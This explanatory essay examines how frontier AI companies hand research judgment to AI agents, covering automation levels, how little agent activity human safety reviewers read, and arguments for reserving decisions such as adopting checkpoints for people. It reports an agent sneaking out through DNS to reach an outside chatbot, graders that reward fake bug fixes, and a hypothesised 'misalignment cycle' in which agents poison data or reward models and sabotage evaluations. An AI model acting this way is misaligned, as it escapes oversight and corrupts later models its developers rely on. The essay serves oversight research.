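# Human judgment steps in automated AI research and the case for preserving them

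## What the human judgment steps in AI research are

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making new AI models and improving existing ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the work on the strongest models. Their main product is the large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that learns from a very large amount of text and then, in further rounds of training, from feedback on its answers. Each new model draws on many smaller pieces of research, such as better ways to choose the text or different ways to score answers.

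Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and now hand over hours of work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Agents write most of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments, and much of what remains with people is judgment. A human judgment step is a point in the research process where a person, not an AI, settles a question that has no automatic check. One such question is whether a program should have been written at all, which a computer can't check the way it can check whether the program runs without errors.

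### One idea, from proposal to new model

A hypothetical but ordinary project shows where these points occur. Companies that train language models filter the web pages they use, often with a small model that gives each page a quality score, and discard pages that score below a cut-off. Suppose a researcher notices that the current filter favours polished, encyclopedia-like prose and discards forum threads in which people work through a physics problem, get it wrong and correct each other. The researcher proposes a new filter that keeps such threads.

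Someone must first decide whether to pursue the idea. The team has perhaps thirty other ideas and computing time for five. No test can rank them in advance, because ranking them requires evidence that the experiments are supposed to produce.

The team then tests the filter by training two small models, identical except for the filter, rather than full-size ones. Someone has to decide how small the models can be. A very small model may be unable to learn anything from worked reasoning, which would make the filter look useless even if it would help at full size. Someone also has to choose the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and decide beforehand how large a gain would count as success.

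Agents are well suited to writing the filter and running it over the pages, and code tests can check most of that work. But someone still has to read a sample of the threads the new filter keeps and judge whether they are any good. The training runs then need little attention unless one becomes unstable halfway and someone has to decide whether to restart or abandon it.

In the results, the model trained on the new data scores two points higher on mathematics and half a point lower on general knowledge. A repeat of the run from a different random starting point gives half the gain. Some of the forum threads also discuss questions from the mathematics benchmark itself, so part of the improvement may come from memorization. These results don't establish whether the filter is better. One careful researcher would call the gain real but modest, while another would remove the suspect threads and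 start again.

The researcher writes two pages for the people who plan the next large model, and has to choose whether to put the lost half point in the first paragraph or the last. Those people then decide whether to adopt the filter. This decision is the hardest to reverse, because a large training run is expensive and the choice can affect later models. Companies build those from the weights, data, reward signals or code of earlier ones, in a chain called a model lineage. If the new filter also dropped most text by people writing in a second language, the effect could persist several models later, and nobody on the project had a benchmark to detect it.

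### Six phases and three human roles

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a general map of this process. It is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about a thousand American occupations by their tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher's job lists tasks as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computers, which is little help in identifying which parts of the job AI has taken over. Epoch AI's much finer list has over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The filter project passes through all six in order and then returns to "decide" when the planners take up the memo.

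Three human roles stand out on this map. Choosing the problem belongs to "decide", and interpreting results, such as arguing over what the two-point gain means, belongs to "analyze". Deciding what to build on fits best under "decide" again, at the end of the cycle, but it also depends heavily on "communicate", since the planners know the experiments mainly through what others tell them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the human part of the company's research in nearly the same way: people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Designing, building and running experiments also involve judgment, such as choosing the size of the small models, but those choices are easier to reverse.

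Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill behind these judgments, which is being good at choosing problems, experiments and next steps where no rule gives the answer. Anthropic includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, and considers taste an area where people still have the advantage. Its description of how a career develops gives some idea of why. A new employee gets a specific fault to fix, a more experienced one gets a goal and works out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve work at all. Taste takes long to acquire because feedback is slow. Researchers may notice within days that an experiment was badly designed, but only after months that the problem was badly chosen. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then gain, and researchers have begun to test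 for it.

### Direction-setting and authorization

A second way to divide the decisions is by what is at stake. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. It defines direction-setting as deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is the approval of steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as a costly training run, the release of a model or the weakening of oversight over AI agents.

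Choosing to work on the filter is direction-setting, and approving the large training run that uses it is authorization. Interpretation is neither, but both kinds of decision depend on it. Whoever approves the run, for example, is also accepting someone's interpretation of the small experiments. A company could therefore have humans make both kinds of decision while agents do all the interpreting, which would leave those humans choosing among conclusions they had no part in reaching.

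Authorization also extends beyond research in the narrow sense. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's tasks cover what to try next, whether to commit large amounts of computing power and what goes into the main model, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A reserved decision is one that a company commits to leaving to people however capable its AI becomes.

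### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do. Pistillo and colleagues write these automation levels as AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below shows the levels for the filter project.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | A researcher reads discarded pages and thinks of the new filter unaided |
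| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, but the work goes on as before | The researcher asks a chatbot to polish the memo |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An AI drafts pieces of the filter code and the researcher checks each one |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent builds the filter and trains the small models; the researcher chooses their size, the benchmarks and the next experiment |
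| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for better mathematics data; an agent comes up with the filter, tests it and recommends it; the researcher approves |
| AL5 | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | Agents find the fault in the old filter, replace it and put the new data into the next model |

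Between AL3 and AL4 the researcher's job changes in kind, from making the choices along the way to approving or rejecting the outcome of an agent's choices.

A high level on the scale does not always mean that AI has taken over much of the judgment. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again without help, but people set the goal in advance and timing the code settles every question that comes up. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment themselves to study an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The project is AL4 by the wording of the scale, and this time the agents were making choices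 that call for taste.

Company-wide averages can also mislead. Pistillo and colleagues note that people may remain involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one particular line of research. The ratings are also rough, and Epoch AI calls its own quite subjective.

### Keeping people informed and keeping them in charge

A human judgment step can keep people informed about what is going on, and it can let them change it. In practice, people can have one without the other. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of oversight, which is the extent to which an actor understands the AI research process and exercises informed control over it.

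Outside evaluators can have knowledge without control. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would place evaluators from several independent organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their listed duties are verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics. An evaluator with those duties could know as much about the new filter as anyone on the team and still have no vote on whether to use it.

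Sometimes people know that something is wrong with a run hours before they stop it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor, an AI system that reads other agents' activity and flags what looks wrong, caught this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The reviewer may have spent some of that time working out what the agent was doing, and so may have been only partly informed for a while.

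The reverse case, being in charge without being informed, is more familiar to anyone who has managed a project too large to follow. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks for reasons they do not understand, and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". This person can presumably still stop the agents or give them other work. A single anonymous remark is not evidence of how common this condition is, but a change in routine could also cause it. Epoch AI remarks that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they have other ways of communicating with each other. Without the memo about the filter, the planners would have the same powers as before but know much less about what they were approving.

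### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic theory of what happens to a decision-maker in that position. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Top executives, for instance, have the right to reject their divisions' projects but often approve them without a serious look.

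The theory rests on a small model. A principal hires an agent (in economics, anyone who acts on another's behalf) to look into several possible projects that at first seem identical. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. By putting in effort she learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, while the agent learns it with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected gain is therefore

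*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − (the cost of her effort).

For example, if a research lead has so many proposals to approve that *E* is only 0.1, and the AI agents know their proposals well enough that *e* is 0.9, the lead's own choice prevails 10% of the time and the agents' choice 81% of the time, even though the lead always has the final say. Before the cost of effort, the lead's expected payoff is 0.83*B* if α is 0.9, but only 0.34*B* if α is 0.3. The payoff therefore depends mostly on whether the agents' preferences match the lead's, which the lead's approval does not ensure.

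In this model, rubber-stamping, or approving proposals without forming one's own judgment, is sensible for an uninformed principal, because overruling the agent would mean guessing and some of the projects are very bad. This holds only while α is above zero. If the agent's proposals did harm on average, a principal who could not tell good proposals from bad ones would do better to refuse them all. In these terms, much of the disagreement about human approval of AI research is about the value of α.

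Aghion and Tirole also explain how overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. Their example is the outside member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis is finished and by then can hardly do anything except accept it. They also see a benefit in giving up control, since a subordinate who does not expect to be overruled puts more effort into finding good projects. This benefit may not carry over to AI agents, whose effort depends more on their training and computing budget than on whether they expect to be overruled. The argument about information carries over easily, and Pistillo and colleagues apply it directly to people who approve agents' proposals.

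### Three positions

There are three main views on what companies should do with the human judgment steps as AI improves. The first is to keep some of them, even where AI would decide as well or better, because making these decisions keeps people informed and in charge. The second is to drop them, on the grounds that human judgment adds less as AI gets better and can do harm by delaying good work or giving false reassurance. The third is to hand each step over to AI once there is good evidence that AI handles it reliably.

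## How much judgment AI researchers now hand to AI

Nearly all the public figures on this question come from AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, and each counts differently. Pistillo and colleagues sort the evidence by what a company can hand to agents: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. According to them, companies have handed over most of the work, are quickly handing over review, and have gone least far in handing over decisions. A company can let agents write nearly all its code while people still choose every problem, so a high share of agent-written code is weak evidence about who makes the decisions.

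### Doing the work

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. In May 2026 the share was more than 80%, by Anthropic's own count. By November 2026 it had passed 90%, according to a company statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

These percentages measure who wrote the code, not who thought of it. Claude writes the code whether an engineer dictates a change almost line by line or types "fix the crash". The percentages are also so close to their maximum that they could barely rise even if engineers gave increasingly vague instructions over the next year.

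Producing more code with AI can leave engineers less time to judge each line. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. But someone is still responsible for all the code that gets merged. If an engineer who used to spend half the day typing and half reading and thinking now does no typing, they have twice as much time to review eight times as much code, so each line gets a quarter of the attention it got before.

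OpenAI adds up how long agents run across its research organisation, converts the total into eight-hour workdays and compares it with the number of days its people work. Until June 2026, the agents' total was below the human total. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure in OpenAI's November update was 5.7.

An agent-workday measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a bug. The human side of the ratio counts everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the usage data cover most but not all of the tools. Single projects can also distort such ratios. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow,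 for which the company ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 110,000 agent-workdays. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents generated.

Use of agents varies widely among researchers. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices the company charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. The company-wide ratio therefore averages over people who consult an agent occasionally and people who manage many agents.

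How often agents succeed is more informative than how long they run. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's November success rate as 46% on delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and Udinmwen specifies that the agents finished them without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model efficiently. A computer can test inference code, so people at OpenAI evidently still do some hard engineering as well as the work that calls for taste.

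The success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably ones they expected to go well. As agents improve, researchers will try them on harder tasks, so the success rate could stay level while delegation grows.

Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, that one team stopped holding office hours, and that posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Most of the questions were probably routine, but they were also one way people learned what was going wrong in other people's experiments.

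### Reviewing the work

Review can mean checking whether work is good, or checking whether an agent has done something harmful or forbidden. Most public data concern the second kind. For the first kind, Anthropic reports that an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. Looking back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is useful because Anthropic's engineers had let all of those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

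Anthropic uses two sets of monitors for harmful behaviour, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's September measurements. A real-time system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and the 50 or so with the highest priority each week reach a person.

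Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work backwards to it. The company says that the second system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are 0.2% of the total, the total is 50 million a week, and if they are 0.1%, it is 100 million. The share that people review is then

50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%, or 50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005%.

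A person on the safety side therefore reads between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. OpenAI's own reporting implies that it escalated a larger share of its agents' internal coding sessions for review, between 0.001% and 0.01%. Pistillo and colleagues use a cautious figure of less than 0.01% for both companies.

The inputs are rough. Anthropic rounds its numbers, and they cover only its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents run at a time. A transcript may record two minutes of work or two days, so a share of transcripts is not strictly a share of activity. These limitations would not change the general size of the result.

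A bigger problem is that the result counts only safety review by dedicated staff. It leaves out the researcher who reads an agent's results before deciding what to do next, and the engineer who reads its code. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, which a reader could easily take to mean that nobody looks at the rest, but their main text specifies "dedicated human safety review". People clearly look at much more than 0.01%. At OpenAI, they stepped in at least once in over half of the longer tasks that agents completed successfully, which they could hardly have done without looking at the work.

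Researchers read an agent's work to find out whether it does what they asked for, so their reading is a poor substitute for safety review. Someone who asked for a new web-page filter will read the scores and perhaps some of the code to see whether the filter works, but is unlikely to go through several hours of commands to check whether the agent used a password without permission. The company relies on its monitors, and on the people who review what the monitors escalate, to catch that kind of misconduct.

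Those people see cases that AI systems have selected. If the ranking is good, reading the 50 worst cases is a much better use of their time than reading 50 at random. But if the monitors consistently miss some type of behaviour, it will not be among the 50, and the readers will have no way of noticing. Little is known about how well this last stage works. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

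The human review stage also has little capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human attention. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them. They concede that a company could speed up review in an emergency, but doubt that it could do so enough.

### Deciding

Anthropic estimates that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Of the available figures, this comes closest to measuring judgment. "Leads" is Anthropic's word for AL4, the level at which people supervise and approve. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which implies that roughly two thirds was at AL3. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

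According to IT之家, Anthropic arrived at these numbers by sampling its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracting about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance judged the level of automation.

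So Claude rated its own contribution, largely from what employees and agents had written down. Agents log everything they do, while researchers can make decisions in conversation that never appear in Slack, so the ratings could overstate the agents' share. Claude might also have trouble telling AL3 from AL4, because they differ in who made the choices along the way. No automatic record exists of whose idea something was, so these ratings can't be checked the way Anthropic checked a model's labels in a study of how customers use Claude Code. In that study, automatic records confirmed that over 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes.

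*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, lists what outsiders would need to verify the index: a method that all companies share, and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could do that check.

The most extensive outside assessment so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows some of the difficulties. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a related but different question. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Pistillo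 and colleagues report METR's finding that AI systems are probably helping Anthropic to improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. They also note that a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety dropped out of the project partway through.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing AI important high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise from under 1% that way, but by the definition of AL4, a person still makes the request and approves the outcome. Elsewhere they say that people still set the broad direction, and that the most consequential approvals remain with chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

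The choices in between have moved to AI. In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of context and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Once the engineer had decided that the problem was worth solving, Claude made all the decisions about how to solve it. In the web-filter project, the same division would let the agent choose the size of the small models and the benchmarks, and those choices can determine whether the filter looks good.

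Safety research seems to be one of the areas where AI leads most. According to Park, safety accounted for 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, but 12% of the computing used for research that AI led. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, and safety work often needs relatively little of it. Still, the agents' new responsibilities seem to include work meant to keep later agents under control.

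OpenAI has published no automation levels, but two of its August figures are relevant to decisions. The company sorted the text its agents produce into Epoch AI's categories of research work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is decent evidence that researchers were not asking agents to write long research agendas. It is weaker evidence that agents had little influence on plans, because planning takes few words. An agent can recommend adopting a filter in one sentence, even though the filter's code may run to thousands of lines.

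The other figure measures how often people intervened. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The classifier excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which may well have included those that needed the most judgment. An intervention could also be anything from correcting the agent's whole approach to reminding it where a file was.

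Human interventions at Anthropic have been falling for a year. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. This makes the rate hard to use as a measure of good judgment, because people correct an agent less both when it makes fewer mistakes and when they have stopped checking, and the two can look much alike in a session transcript.

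### Final choices and the people who make them

None of these figures shows who made each final decision. Even a count of those decisions could overstate how much judgment people have kept, because it would include only the choices that someone recognised as decisions. In a long stretch of work, an agent may drop a few odd data points, settle on a default setting and give up on an approach after one failed attempt. If it never mentions these choices, they won't be counted as anyone's decisions. The human share of recorded decisions could then stay high while more and more of the project went unrecorded.

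The larger difficulty is that the person who makes the final choice may have done little to shape it. Suppose an agent working on the web filter tries twelve cut-off scores, reports on three and recommends the middle one, and the researcher agrees. The researcher made the final choice, but the agent decided which three options the researcher would see, what evidence came with each and which of them sounded sensible. If we counted only final choices, a research lead with formal authority but almost no real authority would score 100%.

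Counting final choices can also understate human judgment. A researcher who writes a project's scoring rubric, as people did for Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones, influences hundreds of later choices without making any of them. All of those choices would be counted as the agents' own.

Finding out who shaped a decision takes different evidence, such as how often people reject the agent's recommendations, or what they would have chosen had they looked at the problem first. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which people usually picked the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour, and all of those picks would be recorded as human decisions.

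## Human decisions on what goes into training runs and later models

A researcher who accepts an agent's bad recommendation about a small experiment usually wastes a few days. A bad recommendation about what to train the next model on does more harm, because the resulting fault becomes part of that model. Anyone who later looks for the fault may also be using a model that has it.

Decisions about what goes into training runs and later models usually have longer-lasting effects than other research judgments do by themselves. A badly chosen problem wastes time only until work on it stops. A misread result does lasting harm mainly when someone builds on it. The stakes of developing a new model may also be rising. Chan and colleagues point out that if automation speeds up AI progress, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

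### Four routes from one model to the next

An earlier model can affect a later one in the same lineage through its weights, the data it wrote or filtered, the reward signals it supplied, and the code and evaluations it produced.

Companies often start a new model from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier model's weights. The new model inherits everything the earlier one learned, including any habit that nobody noticed, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Further training may weaken the habit by accident, but engineers can't delete it directly because they usually can't tell which of the billions of weights produce it. Training the model against the habit may remove it, or may only suppress it in situations like those in the training. It is more reliable to go back to a checkpoint from before the habit arose, but this takes more computing because engineers must repeat all the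 training since then, for that model and for every model built from it. They can do this only if the company kept the checkpoint and knows when the habit began.

Agents already generate and filter text for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Errors in the generated text go into the next model. If a model wrongly filters out a page, people reading the dataset won't see that it is missing. Repairing a dataset can be easy. If each document carries a label for the model that wrote it, an engineer can remove the bad ones in an afternoon, and if the company kept the raw web pages, it can filter them again. But every model that learned from the old dataset needs retraining. Teams also reuse datasets, so the fault can reach models that share no weights with the one that caused it.

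Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another model. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound certain, thousands of rounds of training may make the new model sound far more certain than the grader itself. A small fault in the grader can therefore grow during training, and it will look like progress because the rising scores come from the same grader. To remove the fault, engineers have to replace the grader and repeat the reinforcement learning, though they can keep the pre-training. If the new model has meanwhile graded another model, they have to repeat that model's training too.

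Code is the easiest of these to repair, since engineers can read it and restore an earlier version, but removing a bug doesn't fix the models already trained with it. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it is safe, affect later models less directly. A faulty evaluation can change which model people choose, though it doesn't alter any weights. If an agent writes a test for deception that every model passes, people may pick the more deceptive of two candidates as the basis for the next model. To undo that, they would have to write a sound test, run it on the old models and reconsider each choice that relied on the faulty one.

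Faulty evaluations also make the other faults harder to find, since people rely on tests to notice problems with weights, data or rewards. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents already create test data and test environments, and filter, summarise and analyse the findings. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity".

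### The misalignment cycle

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such a model, working as an agent inside an AI company, could use these routes to make its successors misaligned as well. They call this a "misalignment cycle", and the argument has five steps:

1. Companies can't yet train models that reliably pursue the intended goals, so some of their agents may be misaligned.
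2. Evaluations don't reliably tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one, so a company may give such an agent research work without knowing it.
3. That work lets the agent influence how the company trains and tests the next model.
4. The agent uses its influence to make the successor misaligned, and sabotages the evaluations that would reveal this.
5. The company puts the successor, which is more capable, to work on the model after that.

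The early steps have good support. Leaders of AI companies openly say that they have not solved alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the intended goals. Pistillo and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish it from the company's production models. This shows that the evaluations can miss a misaligned model, but not how many misaligned models exist. Agents also plainly do work that affects training and testing.

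The fourth step has the least support. Pistillo and colleagues list several ways an agent could carry it out, such as poisoning the training data, poisoning the reward model, or slowing down alignment research. But the agent would also need goals that extend beyond its current task, and a model that has learned to cheat on tests, though misaligned, has no obvious reason to influence whether its successor cheats. The agent would also need enough skill to act without a monitor or another agent noticing, and the change it made would have to survive the rest of the successor's training. Pistillo and colleagues point out that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those incidents are evidence that agents take harmful actions nobody asked for, but not that they try to shape their successors.

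A weaker version of the argument does not assume intent. Models that write training data and grade answers tend to make their successors resemble them. A fault that raises scores also tends to stay, because people keep changes that raise scores. Accidental faults are less alarming than deliberate ones because no agent is trying to conceal them, but expecting them requires fewer assumptions.

How long a fault lasts depends on how reliably each model passes it on. If each model has a 70% chance of passing it on, the fault has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of surviving four successions, and most faults die out fairly soon. At 95%, the chance of surviving four successions is about 81%. Pistillo and colleagues go further and say that misalignment would compound. This would require more capable successors to pass on their faults more reliably or add new ones. Pistillo and colleagues give no numbers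 and present the cycle as a possibility. They also say that it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement and could begin with today's agents.

The cycle stops if, in any generation, someone who is not relying on the lineage's own agents finds the fault and refuses to build on that model. This is a reason to have people decide what to build on, even if they are worse than AI at most other research decisions, provided they can find such faults.

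### Checking a result before it enters the main run

Suppose a company asks an agent to make its next model better at fixing bugs. The agent develops a new grader for the reinforcement learning, which runs a program's tests to see whether a fix works and adds a small bonus if the fix is short. After trying the grader on models of three sizes, the agent recommends it for the main training run, and a person has to decide whether to use it.

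Part of the decision is judging whether the gain will hold at full scale. The agent's report shows that the new grader led to six percentage points more bugs fixed than the old one in the smallest trial, four points more with ten times as much computing power, and two points more with a hundred times as much. The average gain of four points hides this decline. The main run will use 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest trial. If the gain keeps falling by two points with each tenfold increase, it will be zero at 1,000 times and minus two points at 10,000 times. Three trials can't show whether the decline will continue or level off. Another trial at 1,000 times would help, but it would use a tenth as much computing power as the main run.

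The approver also has to judge whether the metric measured what the company wanted. The grader counts a bug as fixed if the program passes its tests. In the largest trial, that was true of 60% of bugs with the old grader and 62% with the new one. The approver reads 50 of the supposed fixes from each model. With the old grader, four of the 50 are fakes that pass the tests without repairing anything, for example by writing the expected answer directly into the program. With the new grader, nine are fakes, perhaps because a fake is usually shorter than a repair. If these samples are typical, the share of bugs that each model really fixed is

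old grader: 60% × 46/50 = 55.2%

new grader: 62% × 41/50 = 50.8%

The new grader would then have made the model worse at fixing bugs. The difference between four and nine could be chance in samples this small, so the approver should look at a few hundred more before rejecting the idea.

The hardest thing to judge is how the change affects properties that nobody tested. The agent measured only bug fixing. A bonus for short fixes might also teach the model to leave out error messages or to say less about what it changed, and saying less would make its work harder to review once it becomes an agent itself. No set of tests can cover every possible side effect, so the approver has to work out from the grader's design which ones are likely and check for those.

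A capable agent could do much of this work, such as plotting the trend, reading the fixes and suggesting possible side effects. Someone still has to decide when to stop checking and whether a delay is worthwhile. A cautious approver might drop the bonus, order the larger trial and keep the old grader for now. If the company adopts the new grader instead, and the resulting model writes training code and grades its successor, it could pass on a tendency to produce fake fixes through both the code and the grades.

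### What companies leave to people

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release). OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the final say to the company's leadership, which approves or rejects recommendations from a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

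The decision to release a model has had the most formal attention. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, apply to models the company has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. But a model can do much to shape its successor without being released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a much earlier check, in which a company would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier (most advanced) model.

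Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy. Pistillo and colleagues, citing version 3.4 (in effect since July 2026), count this officer among the people who make the most consequential decisions.

These arrangements show who decides now, but Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions, if any, companies reserve for humans. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. The statement appears in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not said which decisions the requirement would cover.

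According to the same filing, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight and an adequate understanding of the process. It is therefore considering a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy that would keep frontier development under human control. The statement is a prediction about safety rather than a ban, so it would not prevent Anthropic from allowing full autonomy if the company came to believe that was safe.

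Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. In a second amendment the next day, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had determined that the company met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

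Pistillo and colleagues offer a list of decisions that companies could reserve for people:

- approving a costly pre-training run
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening oversight over AI agents
- using a checkpoint as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on the basis of risk assessments and safety criteria
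- deprecating, retiring or replacing models

They mean it as a starting point for a standard list that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, could draw up. Elsewhere they add decisions to shut down agents or training runs. If only people can shut down agents or runs, an agent that is doing harm can carry on until a person acts. A company could avoid this by letting monitors stop a run and requiring a person to restart it.

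The list's item about checkpoints directly covers inheritance through weights, but there is no separate item for adopting a dataset, a grader or an evaluation. The bug-fixing grader would come to a person's attention only if the company treated its adoption as scaling up an experiment, or if whoever approved the main run asked what the run included.

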